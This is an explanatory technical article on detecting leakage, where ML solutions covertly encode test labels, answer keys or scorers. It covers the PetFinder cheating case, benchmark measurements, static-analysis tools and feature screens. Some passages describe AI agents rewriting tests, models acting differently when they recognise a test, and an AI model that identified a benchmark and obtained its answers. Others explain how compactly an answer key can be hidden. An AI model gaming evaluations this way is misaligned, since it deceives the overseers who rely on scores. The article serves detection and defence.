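# Detecting optimizer solutions that covertly encode the evaluation target

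## What it means for a solution to encode the evaluation target

A solution to a machine-learning problem encodes its evaluation target when it carries information about the answers, the scoring code or the test, and scores better because of it. Its score then overstates how well it will do in real use. People who build predictive models usually call this leakage. The solution may be a column in a table, a trained model, a program or a set of predictions, and it may come from a person, a search program or an AI agent. The encoding is covert when an ordinary look at the solution does not reveal it.

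### The PetFinder.my contest

In 2019 PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, ran a contest on Kaggle, a platform that ranks entrants' predictions against hidden answers. Entrants had to predict from a pet's profile how quickly someone would adopt it. A team called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize with a score of 0.912 out of 1, but Kaggle disqualified it in January 2020. According to VICE's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, BestPetting had obtained the test answers, probably by scraping them from the web, and had built them into its code. The software company DataRobot described how the team hid the answers in what looked like a random identifier for each row. Functions with generic names such as "get_dict" and "process", nested many calls deep, turned the identifiers back into answers.

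Kaggle's scoring did not catch this. Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth in the contest, found the trick nine months after it closed, while he was putting the winning code into service as a volunteer for PetFinder.my. He calculated that the entry would have scored 0.427526 without the stolen answers, which would have placed it about 100th.

It is unclear how many answers the team used. Andy Koh, the founder of PetFinder.my, wrote that "only some of the encoded answers were used", to keep the score realistic. VICE reported that the team swapped in scraped data for one in every ten pets, which looks far too low given the scores. The model's own predictions fell 0.5725 short of a perfect score. Correct answers for a random tenth of the pets should close about a tenth of that gap, giving a score of roughly 0.48. Reaching 0.912 would take correct answers for something like 85% of the pets.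 This rough estimate assumes that the team did not pick out the pets its model got most wrong.

### The terms

The PetFinder.my case has all the parts that later cases share:

- An *optimizer* is any process that proposes solutions and keeps those that score better. BestPetting was one. A search program, a training run and an AI agent are others.
- A *solution* is what the optimizer hands in: a feature (an input column), a model, a program, a method or a set of predictions.
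- The *evaluation target* is whatever the scorer computes the score from, such as the labels (the correct answers for each case), an answer key, a set of tests or the scoring code.
- A *leak* is information about the evaluation target that reaches a solution and would not be available in real use. Here it was the adoption outcomes of the test pets.
- The *route* is the path by which the leak gets in. Here it was probably scraping.
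- The *encoding* is the form in which the solution carries the leak. Here it was the false identifiers and the functions that decoded them.
- *Score inflation* is the score with the leak minus the score the same solution would get without it. For BestPetting that is 0.912 − 0.4275, or about 0.48.

A solution can encode the evaluation target without containing anything that looks like an answer. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) considers programs that choose which features to give a model in each case. Suppose such a program provides a patient's age whenever the patient is ill and the patient's weight whenever the patient is well. Both are legitimate inputs, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis. The paper's formal condition for preventing this is that, given the values of the selected features, also knowing that this program selected them must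 not change the probability of a label.

### When information is legitimate

Every predictive model uses information about its target, but *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) counts this as leakage only when the information "should not be legitimately available to mine from". In practice, information is a leak if it would not be available when someone needs the prediction, however well it predicts on the data at hand. Summarizing this work, *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, describes the typical result as excellent performance offline followed by silent failure in production.

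Applying the rule requires knowledge of the field as well as the data. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives the example of a study that predicted hypertension using anti-hypertensive drugs as an input. The model would have no such record for a new patient without a diagnosis, and the prediction is trivial for a patient already on the drugs. Recognizing the problem requires knowing what the drugs are for. Kapoor and Narayanan chose not to subdivide this kind of leak because the judgment depends so heavily on the field.

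The same information can be a leak in one use and legitimate in another. Claudia Perlich, a co-author of the 2012 paper, described an example on the Data Skeptic podcast episode *Predictive Models on Random Data*. In a contest to identify breast cancer from medical images, her team accidentally discovered that adding the patient's ID number improved the model by about 30%. The ID numbers fell into four groups. About 30% of patients in the lowest group had cancer and none in the highest did, compared with 6% overall. The organisers had pooled data from four sites, apparently including both screening and treatment facilities, so the ID number indicated where a patient had been examined. That information wouldn't help at a fifth site, but a model meant only for the original four could legitimately use it, and Perlich thought the location should then be added openly.

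Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly, to include test sets drawn from the wrong population. One example is a study of autism prediction that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Leaving them out makes the score too high, but it gives the model no information about the answers. Under the narrower rule, the study has an unrepresentative test set, not a leak, and the remedy is a better sample of cases.

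### Four forms

Leaked features are the oldest form. DataRobot gives the example of a bank that predicts loan defaults from applications and includes a column showing whether a collections agency was called in. The column almost gives the answer, so the model looks close to perfect on past data, but the column is empty for new applications.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. In an example from *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a language model has to forecast the basketball player Kevin Durant's salary as of a date before he signed his contract. If the training text included the news that he had signed for four years and $164 million, the model can divide by four instead of forecasting. Someone forecasting a real future salary doesn't have that news. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses this difference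 to measure leakage. Forecasting skill should change gradually with the date of the question, while memorised answers stop at the end of the training data, so a sudden rise in error at that date points to leakage.

Reward tampering means raising the score by reading or altering the evaluator instead of doing the task. For example, a programming agent that has to make a broken program pass its tests can get a perfect score either by repairing the program or by rewriting the tests.

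The last form is behaviour that depends on recognising the test. qsimeon's *Fork Intelligence* describes a hackathon in which entrants built systems around a small language model that turns a user's request into a call to the right software tool. The top two entries never called the model. They matched requests against fixed text patterns for the benchmark's seven types of tool, and scored 100% on the local tests almost instantly. The best entry that did use the model scored 91.6%. These patterns work only as long as real users ask for the same seven things in much the same words. A language model can do something less crude and behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness, and a model can have it without acting on it.

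In all four forms the score depends on the evaluation target by a path that real use lacks. They differ in what the solution carries and where it sits:

| Form | What the solution carries | Where it sits | What real use lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked features | The label or a close stand-in for it | A column of the input data | The value, which nobody knows yet |
| Contamination | Test items or their answers | The model's weights (its learned numbers) | Earlier text that gives the answer |
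| Reward tampering | The evaluator's contents, or changes to it | Code, files or an agent's actions | A scorer within reach |
| Test recognition | Signs that mark out the test | A rule in the code or a pattern in the weights | Those signs |

The detection methods that can work depend on where the solution encodes the target. For example, scanning columns for suspicious predictors cannot find an answer memorised in a model's weights, and searching the training text cannot find an agent that edits its tests.

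A single case can also combine more than one of these forms. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes a run in which the AI model suspected it was being tested, identified the benchmark and obtained the answers. BestPetting's identifiers were also leaked features, but the code that decoded them kept them hidden.

### Present, used, intended

People arguing about a suspicious result often conflate three questions: whether the solution contains information about the evaluation target, whether it uses that information, and whether anyone intended it to.

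The presence of target information is hard to rule out. In Perlich's cancer data, deleting the patient ID would not have removed the leak. Each scanner had its own calibration, so the average grey level of an image also showed which site it came from. Her model predicted quite well without the ID, and she was sure that it had picked up much of this signal. She concluded that including the ID had been right, because it exposed a fault in the data that would otherwise have gone unnoticed in the images.

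Leaked information can also be present and make little difference to the score. Anthropic checked the results of its Claude Opus 4.6 model on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 hard web-search questions, and flagged 11 answers that a multi-agent version of the system had reached in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, eight of the 11 answers were still right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a loss of three questions. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by almost four times as much.

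Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured score inflation across 2,047 tabular datasets by running the same analysis with and without a single leak. Rescaling the columns using the whole dataset, including the test rows, leaks test information into training. Textbooks commonly warn against this, but it changed the results by 0.005 or less on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

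Whether a person, or perhaps an AI agent, intended to cheat does not change the score. BestPetting cheated deliberately, but the leak in *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of dropout among engineering students, was accidental. The study traced the implausibly good performance of its first models to two administrative variables that the university had recorded after the outcome. Competition organisers can also leak the target by mistake. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) looks back over a decade of Kaggle contests and describes one, on detecting signals from extraterrestrial life, in which the organisers had processed the data in order of its class label. In another, on advertising fraud, events that shared a timestamp were sorted so that the positive cases came last.

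Honest error is common enough to distort whole fields. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage that affected 294 papers in 17 fields, and Roth reports that their running list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. When they corrected the errors in studies of civil war prediction, complex models did not substantively outperform decades-old logistic regression.

An encoding can therefore be covert without anyone hiding it. If an optimizer tries many candidates and one of them picks up a leak, that candidate scores higher and the optimizer keeps it, even if nobody understands why it scored higher. Choosing a candidate by its test score can itself leak information about the test data. Roth trained models in groups of ten that differed only in their random starting point, and reported the one in each group that did best on the test data. This raised the score by 0.045 on average, although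 no model had seen a test answer. CycleGAN, an image-translation network, learned to hide a faint copy of its input in its output, also without anyone intending it.

Perlich described another case, in which a standard procedure produces a model that seems to predict pure noise. In this example, 100 rows have random labels, ten of them positive, and are split into ten blocks of ten. For each block, a model is trained on the other 90 rows and then predicts the block's labels. With nothing to learn, the model can only predict the share of positives it saw in training. If a block contains three positives, the other 90 rows contain seven, and the prediction is 7.8%. If a block contains none, the prediction is 11.1%. Lower predictions therefore go with positive labels. A second model trained on these predictions can reverse the relationship and appear to predict the random labels very well, but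 on new data it does no better than chance. The first round of predictions leaked the labels even though each came from a model that had never seen the row it was predicting.

### Statistics for the later tests

Most detection methods rely on a few measures. If a column has four equally common values, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the label is positive for −2 and 2 and negative for −1 and 1, then the column completely determines the label.

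Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. This column's correlation with the label is 0 because the positive label occurs as often with the lowest value as with the highest.

AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.8 means the score ranks 80 out of 100 such pairs correctly, while 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The column's AUC is 0.5, since 2 exceeds the values of both negative cases and −2 exceeds neither. The threshold for a suspiciously high AUC depends on the problem. Perlich said that for a contest on predicting the stock market, anything above 0.55 meant something was wrong.

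Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of the relation. It does detect the column, because the label starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss, and the column removes all of it. Computer security uses the same idea. IEEE's *Information leakage* describes leakage as the reduction in an attacker's uncertainty about a secret, and notes that a password checker reveals something about the password each time it rejects a guess. A scorer that returns a number for every submission likewise reveals something about the answers it scores against.

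That is why it matters whether test data is merely held out or fresh. A held-out set is data kept from training and used for scoring, possibly many times. A fresh set is data that the optimizer has not seen and that has not been used to give it score feedback. A contest with 1,000 test rows might use 300 of them to score every submission and keep 700 for a single final scoring. The 300 are held out, and the 700 are fresh until the final scoring. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) describes this design and considers a single external scoring at the end perhaps the cleanest arrangement, though organisers often compromise because entrants want feedback. Fresh data can still have flaws from how the dataset was assembled. If the organisers sorted all 1,000 rows by label, the last 700 have the same flaw as the first 300.

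Judging a detector requires both its true positive rate, the share of leaky solutions it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean solutions it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions are leaky, and a detector flags 80 of them and 45 of the 900 clean ones. Its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%, but 45 of its 125 flags, more than a third, are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 solutions were leaky, the same rates would give about 8 correct flags and 50 false ones.

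## Listing the routes a leak can take and deciding where to look first

A search for leaks starts by listing everything the solution from one particular run could read and everything that could have shaped it, including any test scores a developer used to choose between models.

The inventory records who controls each route and whether the route also exists in real use. Whoever controls a route can usually close it. If the optimizer controls a route, its own account of what it did is not independent evidence.

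| Route | What it can carry | Who usually controls it | Does real use have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data columns | The label or a stand-in for it | Whoever collected the data | Only if the value exists when the prediction is due |
| Row order and identifiers | The class, site or date of a row | Whoever assembled the files | Rarely in the same form |
| Preprocessing that uses all rows | Averages, and sometimes labels, of test rows | The optimizer | No |
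| Duplicate rows | Labels of test rows | Whoever assembled the data, or an optimizer that copies rows | Only if the same cases come back |
| Score feedback | A little about the labels with each submission | Whoever runs the scorer | No |
| Training corpus and stored notes | Test items, answers, earlier winning solutions | The model's developer, or whoever built the agent | Only material older than the task |
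| Files and repository history in the sandbox | The answer key, the tests, later fixes | Whoever built the sandbox | No |
| Wording of the test | Signs that this is a test | The test's author | No |

For data columns, researchers can use the model info sheet that Kapoor and Narayanan designed. To answer its 21 questions, a researcher has to argue that training and test data never mixed, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test cases come from the population the claim is about. One argument can cover a whole group of columns, such as a person's location history, but no column can be left out, because a single bad one can cause a leak. Nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

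AI agents add leak routes that are easy to overlook. Agents that build machine-learning models often work from a library of tips, and *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) points out that those tips usually come from the same public competitions as the test tasks. The library may therefore contain the winning solution to the test task. Some developers exclude the target competition by name, but this leaves in material from sequels. The second AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first winner. A date cutoff that limits the agent to material older than its task is safer.

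Checking a sandbox for leaks takes a script and a person to read what it flags. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, searches everything an agent can see for strings that might indicate a leak: the files, the records of model calls and the event log. Across seven tasks the script produced 348 hits, and a person who read them found no real leak. One trigger was the phrase "ground truth", which the agents had used for their own practice cases. The script is deliberately set to flag too much, but it can only find leaks that still contain one of the strings.

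### The size of an answer key

An answer key can be small enough to store in a form that no string search would match. A yes/no label holds one bit, so 1,000 labels split evenly between yes and no fit in 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. Written as ordinary text, that is 168 characters, or about two lines of code. It would also fit in sixteen 64-bit numerical constants.

Imbalanced labels take less space than balanced ones. If 6% of the cases are positive, as in Perlich's cancer data, good compression fits 1,000 labels into about 41 bytes. A partial answer key also takes less space. The first 100 answers of a balanced 1,000-label test take 13 bytes, and they raise the accuracy of a model that otherwise guesses at random from 50% to 55%.

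Limiting the size of a solution is a weak defence, because a model with a million 32-bit weights has room for 32,000 copies of the 125-byte answer key. Some leaks need almost no storage. If someone sorted the test file by label, the rule "the first 500 rows are positive" gives every label. It is more useful to check what the solution had access to than how much it could store.

### Which procedural leaks do the most damage

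Roth measured several of these routes on a common scale, the difference in AUC between a leaky run and a clean one. Both runs use five-fold cross-validation, which splits the rows into five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four. They share the same folds and random seed, so the leak is the only difference. Roth ran 29 experiments on a collection of 2,047 datasets, though some used only part of it. The median dataset has 1,901 rows and 18 columns. Differences below about 0.003 could be noise, based on clean runs that differed only in their seeds.

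| Leak | Roth's class | Mean change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling columns using all rows | Estimation | 0.000 |
| Scaling, encoding and compressing columns using all rows | Estimation | −0.007 |
| Picking the best of 10 model configurations by test score | Selection | +0.040 |
| Picking the best of 10 random seeds by test score | Selection | +0.045 |
| Using the test score to decide when to stop training | Selection | +0.008 |
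| Copying test rows into training, at a 10% rate | Memorization | +0.013 to +0.026 in high-capacity models |
| Splitting at random when real use predicts the future | Boundary | +0.023 |

*Estimation leakage* comes from computing averages, ranges and similar quantities on all rows, including the test rows. One test row barely changes an average over 1,900 rows, which is why the effects of single steps stayed within 0.005. The effect of the three-step chain was slightly larger, but the leaky run scored lower than the clean one.

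*Selection leakage* comes from using test scores to choose what to report. Its size depends on how many candidates the developer compares. Roth found no inflation with one or two configurations, 0.022 with five, 0.040 with ten and 0.044 with nineteen. A developer who tries the practice on two models could easily conclude that it is harmless.

Part of the 0.040 is real improvement, because the clean run picked a configuration at random while the leaky run picked some models that really were better. Roth attributes about 90% of the gain to luck at around 2,000 rows, and about 10% at 10,000 rows. This split assumes that models differing only in their seed are equally good, which Roth did not test. The seed figure is also uncertain. In a second experiment, the effect of choosing the best of ten seeds was 0.016 for random forests, which average many decision trees, and zero for logistic regression,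 which gives the same model every time.

Selection effects should shrink as datasets grow. A measured AUC is the model's true AUC plus a chance error, and picking the highest score tends to select one with a positive error. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows, so four times as many rows should halve it. Roth's seed effect does fall, from 0.137 at 50 rows to 0.059 at 2,000 and 0.007 at 5,000, but it does not follow this rule closely. Starting from the 2,000-row figure, the rule predicts about 0.037 at 5,000 rows. Roth used 239 datasets up to 2,000 rows and 152 large ones beyond that, so some of the drop may come from the change of datasets, and it would be unwise to treat 5,000 rows as a safe threshold.

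*Memorization leakage* comes from training on copies of test rows. It is worst for models that can fit individual rows exactly. When Roth copied test rows into the training data at a 30% rate, inflation was 0.064 greater for an unconstrained decision tree than for logistic regression. Developers can create such copies themselves by duplicating rows of a rare class to balance the data before splitting it. This raised the AUC by 0.247 at 50 rows and 0.069 at 2,000. SMOTE, which blends neighbouring rows into new ones instead of copying them, leaked just as much.

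*Boundary leakage* arises when the test split ignores a boundary that real use must cross. A fraud model must predict next month's fraud from past data, but a random split lets it train on some of next month's rows. Ordinary cross-validation cannot reveal this, because the supposedly clean run has the same fault. Roth therefore compared random splits with chronological ones, using equally large training sets. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, the random split scored 0.023 higher on average. On 92 currency datasets, where past prices should not help, the difference was −0.006. The 0.023 is a rough figure, because only eight of the 14 datasets showed a positive effect, and the effect for credit card fraud was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on the full 284,000.

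These numbers should not be added up. When Roth combined four leaks, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 92% of datasets.

The collection also limits what the ranking covers. It consists mostly of tidy academic tables with yes/no labels, and Roth planted the leaks artificially. The experiments leave out language models, agents, and columns that give away the label. BestPetting gained 0.48 on its contest's scale through such columns. The ranking therefore compares procedural mistakes, and a route missing from it may be far worse than any it includes.

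### Leaks that use the labels

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran a smaller comparison of the same kind, with eight tabular tasks, three types of model and five leaks. Scaling columns using all rows changed the AUC by −0.0001 on average, and filling missing values with medians from all rows changed it by −0.001. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data raised it by 0.015. Choosing columns using the test labels raised it by 0.019, on data to which Sharma had added at least 150 columns of noise.

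The largest effect, 0.024, came from target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of its rows. Suppose a postcode has one training row with label 0 and one test row with label 1. The average is 0.5, but it would be 0 if the test label were 0. The encoded value therefore depends on the label the model has to predict. If the postcode had 50 rows, one test label would move the average by only 0.02.

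Sharma tested this with a random category unrelated to the label, so any gain had to come from the leak. For logistic regression, the gain was 0.059 with about two rows per category, 0.029 with five and 0.006 with fifty. Roth found a similar average effect, 0.021, on 1,208 datasets with real categories. The practical check is to count the rows per category in any column built from labels.

In both studies, it mattered a great deal whether a step used test labels. Sharma did not test selection by score, so there is no second measurement here of Roth's largest effects. Averages also hide the fact that scores near the maximum have little room to rise. Target encoding added 0.098 to the AUC on a dataset about extramarital affairs, where the clean AUC averaged 0.70, and almost nothing on a wine dataset, where it was already 0.997. A small rise in a nearly perfect score is therefore weak evidence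 that the leak is small.

The leak from using labels to choose columns grows with the number of columns. Roth found an average effect of 0.001 on ordinary tables, but 0.018 on those with more than one column per ten rows. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* gives an extreme example, with 200 rows of random numbers in 10,000 columns and labels set by coin toss. Choosing the 25 best columns before splitting the data gives a reported accuracy of 76%, though the true accuracy is 50%.

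### How common leaks are in published science

Where to look also depends on how often each leak occurs. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers from 22 reviews, each covering errors in one field. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, includes 648 papers from 41 reviews. One review of legal research, which examined 171 papers, supplied 156 of the 648.

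Kapoor and Narayanan call their original total a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The total can't be used to estimate a rate for science as a whole, because the reviewed papers weren't a random sample. Among the reviews that report how many papers they covered, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

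The most common error, and the crudest, is having no separate test set, which 14 of the 41 reviews report. Ten report preprocessing training and test data together, and nine report selecting features using both. Only seven report illegitimate features, perhaps because spotting them takes knowledge of the field.

Preprocessing can leak information, even though it looks harmless in the two benchmarks. One of the civil war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected had wrongly reused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in. After they corrected this, the lead of complex models over logistic regression shrank from 0.14 AUC to 0.01. Filling gaps with a column median leaks very little, but methods that use other rows or the outcome can leak much more. The inventory should therefore record what data each step uses as well as its name.

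### An order to work in

Roth recommends auditing selection first, then boundaries, then memorization, and estimation last. That order suits tabular studies with sound columns. For an optimizer that could have reached the answers themselves, a reasonable order is:

1. Routes that can carry labels outright: suspicious columns, identifiers, row order, sandbox files, and stored solutions or training text. A full key gives a perfect score, so the possible damage is larger than for anything Roth measured.
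2. Score feedback, if the optimizer compared more than a handful of candidates, and above all if the test set has fewer than a few thousand rows.
3. Preprocessing that uses labels, such as target encoding with sparse categories or choosing among thousands of columns.
4. Duplicates, if the model can memorise single rows.
5. Scaling and similar steps that never use labels.

If the solution will be used to predict the future, or to predict for new people or places, the way the data was split moves up to second on the list of routes to check. The wording of the test matters only for solutions that can react to it, mainly language models, and for those it belongs near the top of the list.

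### Checking the code automatically

Software can do part of this work by tracing how data moves through a program without running it. The tool in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* distinguishes operations that handle each row separately, such as replacing blanks with zero, from operations that combine rows, such as taking a mean. Only operations that combine rows can move information between them. The tool warns when the result of such an operation on test rows ends up in the training data, when training and test rows overlap, or when a program scores every model on data that it uses repeatedly.

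The tool's developers tested it on notebooks (documents that mix code and results) they had labelled by hand. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 leaks. Hand labelling was also difficult, and the developers had to correct their first labels for seven of 100 notebooks. The tool raised at least one warning in 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks.

*Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* (Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, 2025) describes an analysis that traces data in finer detail, tracking which rows and columns of the source file each table in a program depends on. It also marks a table as tainted if an earlier step combined rows. It reports a leak if the training and test data share source rows, or if they come from the same file and are tainted. One leak it found came from a row-numbering error that put a single row in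 both sets.

On 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, 25 of 27 alarms were real, a precision of 93%. Both false alarms occurred because two functions share a name and only one of them combines rows. Precision does not measure how many leaks the analysis missed. The 25 real alarms came from at most 16 notebooks, under 1% of the total, whereas the earlier tool flagged preprocessing leaks in about 56% of the Kaggle notebooks its developers tried. The notebooks came from different contests and the two tools apply different rules, but the gap is large enough that the absence of an alarm from either tool should not be taken as proof that a notebook has no leaks.

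These tools suit code that AI agents write. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that agents often combine the training and test data before preprocessing, a practice common in Kaggle code, where the aim is to do well on one fixed test set. Roth's companion paper, *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026), proposes stopping such leaks as the program runs. For example, the software would block attempts to score twice on the same test data or to preprocess before the split. It would not stop a model from using test items memorised in earlier training.

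Many leaks leave no trace in code. These tools can't distinguish a line that loads a column called "collections agency" from one that loads "income", and only someone who knows the business can tell which is legitimate. The code also doesn't show that two rows describe the same patient, that someone sorted the file by label, or that a developer scored thirty earlier versions of the notebook on the same test set. Both tools would probably have missed even BestPetting's trick, because its functions turned each pet's identifier into an answer one row at a time, and the tools treat operations on single rows as safe.

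## Screening features for leaked labels, and where correlation thresholds fail

The usual screen for leaked features measures how well each column predicts the label by itself and flags any column whose score passes a cut-off. This is quick, and it finds crude leaks such as a collections-agency column in a table of loan applications. It can't show that a dataset is clean, because when a leak is spread over several columns or confined to a few rows, each column may score below the cut-off.

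### Cut-offs in common tools

H2O's Driverless AI, a program that builds predictive models automatically, has a typical leakage check. According to its documentation page, *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI*, the program first fits a model to all the columns to find the important ones, then fits a simple model to each of those alone. It doesn't check the unimportant columns, which could be a weakness when several columns carry the same leak, because the first model may rely on one and ignore the rest. It is therefore sensible to run the check again after deleting a flagged column.

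Other tools do much the same with different scores. One Model's *What does One AI mean when it marks a column* describes a random forest fitted to each column alone. DataRobot's *Data quality checks* uses the normalised Gini score, which for a yes/no label is 2 × AUC − 1. BlueCast, a Python library, uses plain correlation for numerical columns. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, presents an R package for finding leaks in biomedical studies, which rescales AUC to 2 × |AUC − 0.5|. It helps to convert the defaults to one scale:

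| Tool | Default cut-off | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless AI | AUC of 0.8 to notify the user, 0.95 to detect a leak, 0.999 to drop the column | 0.8, 0.95, 0.999 |
| One AI | AUC of 0.85 to drop the column | 0.85 |
| DataRobot | Gini of 0.85 for moderate risk, 0.975 for high risk and exclusion | 0.925, 0.9875 |
| bioLeak | Score of 0.9 to flag the column | 0.95 |
| BlueCast | Correlation of 0.9 to flag the column | About 0.998 |

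The last figure assumes two equally common classes whose values follow bell curves of equal width. One AI would therefore remove a column with an AUC of 0.93 from the model, DataRobot and Driverless AI would raise a warning about it, and bioLeak and BlueCast would not flag it. None of these pages includes evidence for its cut-off.

### Five ways to score a column

The screens rely on a handful of measures. In the formulas below, f is the feature and y is the label.

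- *Pearson correlation* is cov(f, y) / (sd(f) × sd(y)), the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations.
- *Single-feature AUC* is the AUC of the column's own values used as the score, with a tie counting as half.
- The *lookup score* L(f) is the accuracy of guessing, for each value of the column, the most common label among the rows with that value. As a formula, L(f) = Σ (n_v / N) × max p(c | v), where n_v of the N rows have value v and p(c | v) is the share of those rows with label c. The adjusted score is L*(f) = (L(f) − p_maj) / (1 − p_maj), where p_maj is the share of the most common label.
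- *Token purity* is the share of rows whose value, read as text, occurs with only one label in the whole table.
- *Normalised mutual information*, or NMI, is 2 × I(f; y) / (H(f) + H(y)), where I is the mutual information and H is the entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits.

The adjustment in L* matters when one label is rare. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, used it on DS2OS, a dataset of traffic between connected devices in which 97.2% of rows are normal and the rest are attacks. Always guessing "normal" is right 97.2% of the time, so every column has an L of at least 0.972. The operation-type column has an L of 0.9724 but scores only 0.015 after adjustment. The timestamp scores 0.9999 before adjustment and 0.998 after.

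The measures can disagree completely about the same column. This table scores four invented columns on eight rows, four with each label:

| Column | Values with label 0 | Values with label 1 | Correlation | AUC | L* | Purity | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.71 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Deviation | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −2, −2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
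| Spelling | "0" in all four | "0.0" in all four | Undefined | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row number | 1, 4, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 5, 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the amount column, the values 1 and 3 each determine the label, while the value 2 leaves both labels equally likely. The lookup is right for six of the eight rows, so L* is (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. The deviation column is the earlier example of a column that has zero correlation with the label but still determines it. Correlation and AUC also miss the spelling column because its values are all zero when read as numbers. L* and purity catch both columns, but they also give a perfect score to the row number, which is arbitrary and would be useless on new rows. NMI gives the row number a lower score because it has so many values, but it lowers the deviation column's score for the same reason.

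### The Edge-IIoTset audit

The spelling column is modelled on a real leak. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, 2026) audited Edge-IIoTset, a standard dataset for training software to detect attacks on industrial sensors and controllers. Published results on it cluster above 99%.

A network packet uses only some protocols, so many of its fields have no value. The dataset writes a zero in those fields. Its creators processed normal traffic and attack traffic separately, however, and the two passes spelled the zero differently. The instructions distributed with the dataset tell researchers to treat seven columns as categories, which turns "0" and "0.0" into two separate categories. Galal read the columns as text and counted how often each spelling occurred with each label. These are four of the seven columns, on a subset of 157,800 rows:

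| Column | Rows with "0" (normal / attack) | Rows with "0.0" (normal / attack) | Purity | Accuracy of this column alone | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mqtt.topic | 23,055 / 0 | 0 / 133,499 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| dns.qry.name.len | 24,272 / 0 | 0 / 133,272 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| http.request.version | 0 / 55,276 | 24,301 / 71,027 | 0.396 | 0.846 | 0.138 |
| http.referer | 0 / 30,399 | 24,301 / 102,810 | 0.194 | 0.846 | 0.078 |

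Four columns, including the first two in the table, each identify every attack in the subset without any information about how the network behaved. Their NMI is slightly below 1 because they also contain a few real values. For example, mqtt.topic contains the name of a temperature and humidity sensor in 1,246 normal rows.

The web (HTTP) columns show how L* can miss a leak. Their lookup accuracy of 0.846 equals the share of attacks in the data, so L* is zero. Yet http.request.version has 62,472 rows whose values occur only in attacks, and for 55,276 of them the value is just the spelling "0". These rows don't improve the lookup because its default prediction is already "attack". Ranking the values by their share of attacks gives an AUC of about 0.73, which is also below every cut-off in the first table.

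Galal then trained six standard classifiers on 15 splits of the data. When Galal followed the official instructions, five of them reached an accuracy of exactly 1.0000 on every split and the sixth averaged 0.99998. One of the five was naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as unrelated once the label is known. It should perform poorly on this task, and Galal included it as a check because a perfect score from a weak model suggests that some feature contains the answer. With the spelling corrected, its macro-F1 (a score that weighs both classes equally) fell from 1.00 to 0.70, and the best model's fell to 0.95. The corrected version also removed duplicates and recoded long text fields, so the spelling may not explain the whole drop, but duplicates made up only 0.52% of the rows.

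The leak went unreported for about four years. One likely reason is that pandas, the usual Python library for loading tables, reads "0" and "0.0" as the same number, so a researcher who inspects the loaded columns sees no difference. Galal tried four common ways of turning categories into numbers, and all of them preserved the leak. The common practice of dropping features that correlate strongly with one another would still leave one of the four leaking columns, which is enough for a perfect score.

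A pure column can be legitimate if the classes really are that easy to separate. Galal therefore relied on a narrower test of whether the way a missing value is written reveals the label. No real property of network traffic could explain such a link. After Galal rebuilt the dataset from the raw recordings, processing them all the same way, the highest purity among the seven columns was 0.029.

### Leaks spread over several columns

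Each of the four leaking columns in Edge-IIoTset gives away the label by itself. Someone who wanted to hide the label could split it between two columns. The first holds a random coin toss for each row. The second repeats the coin toss where the label is 0 and reverses it where the label is 1:

| First column | Second column | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

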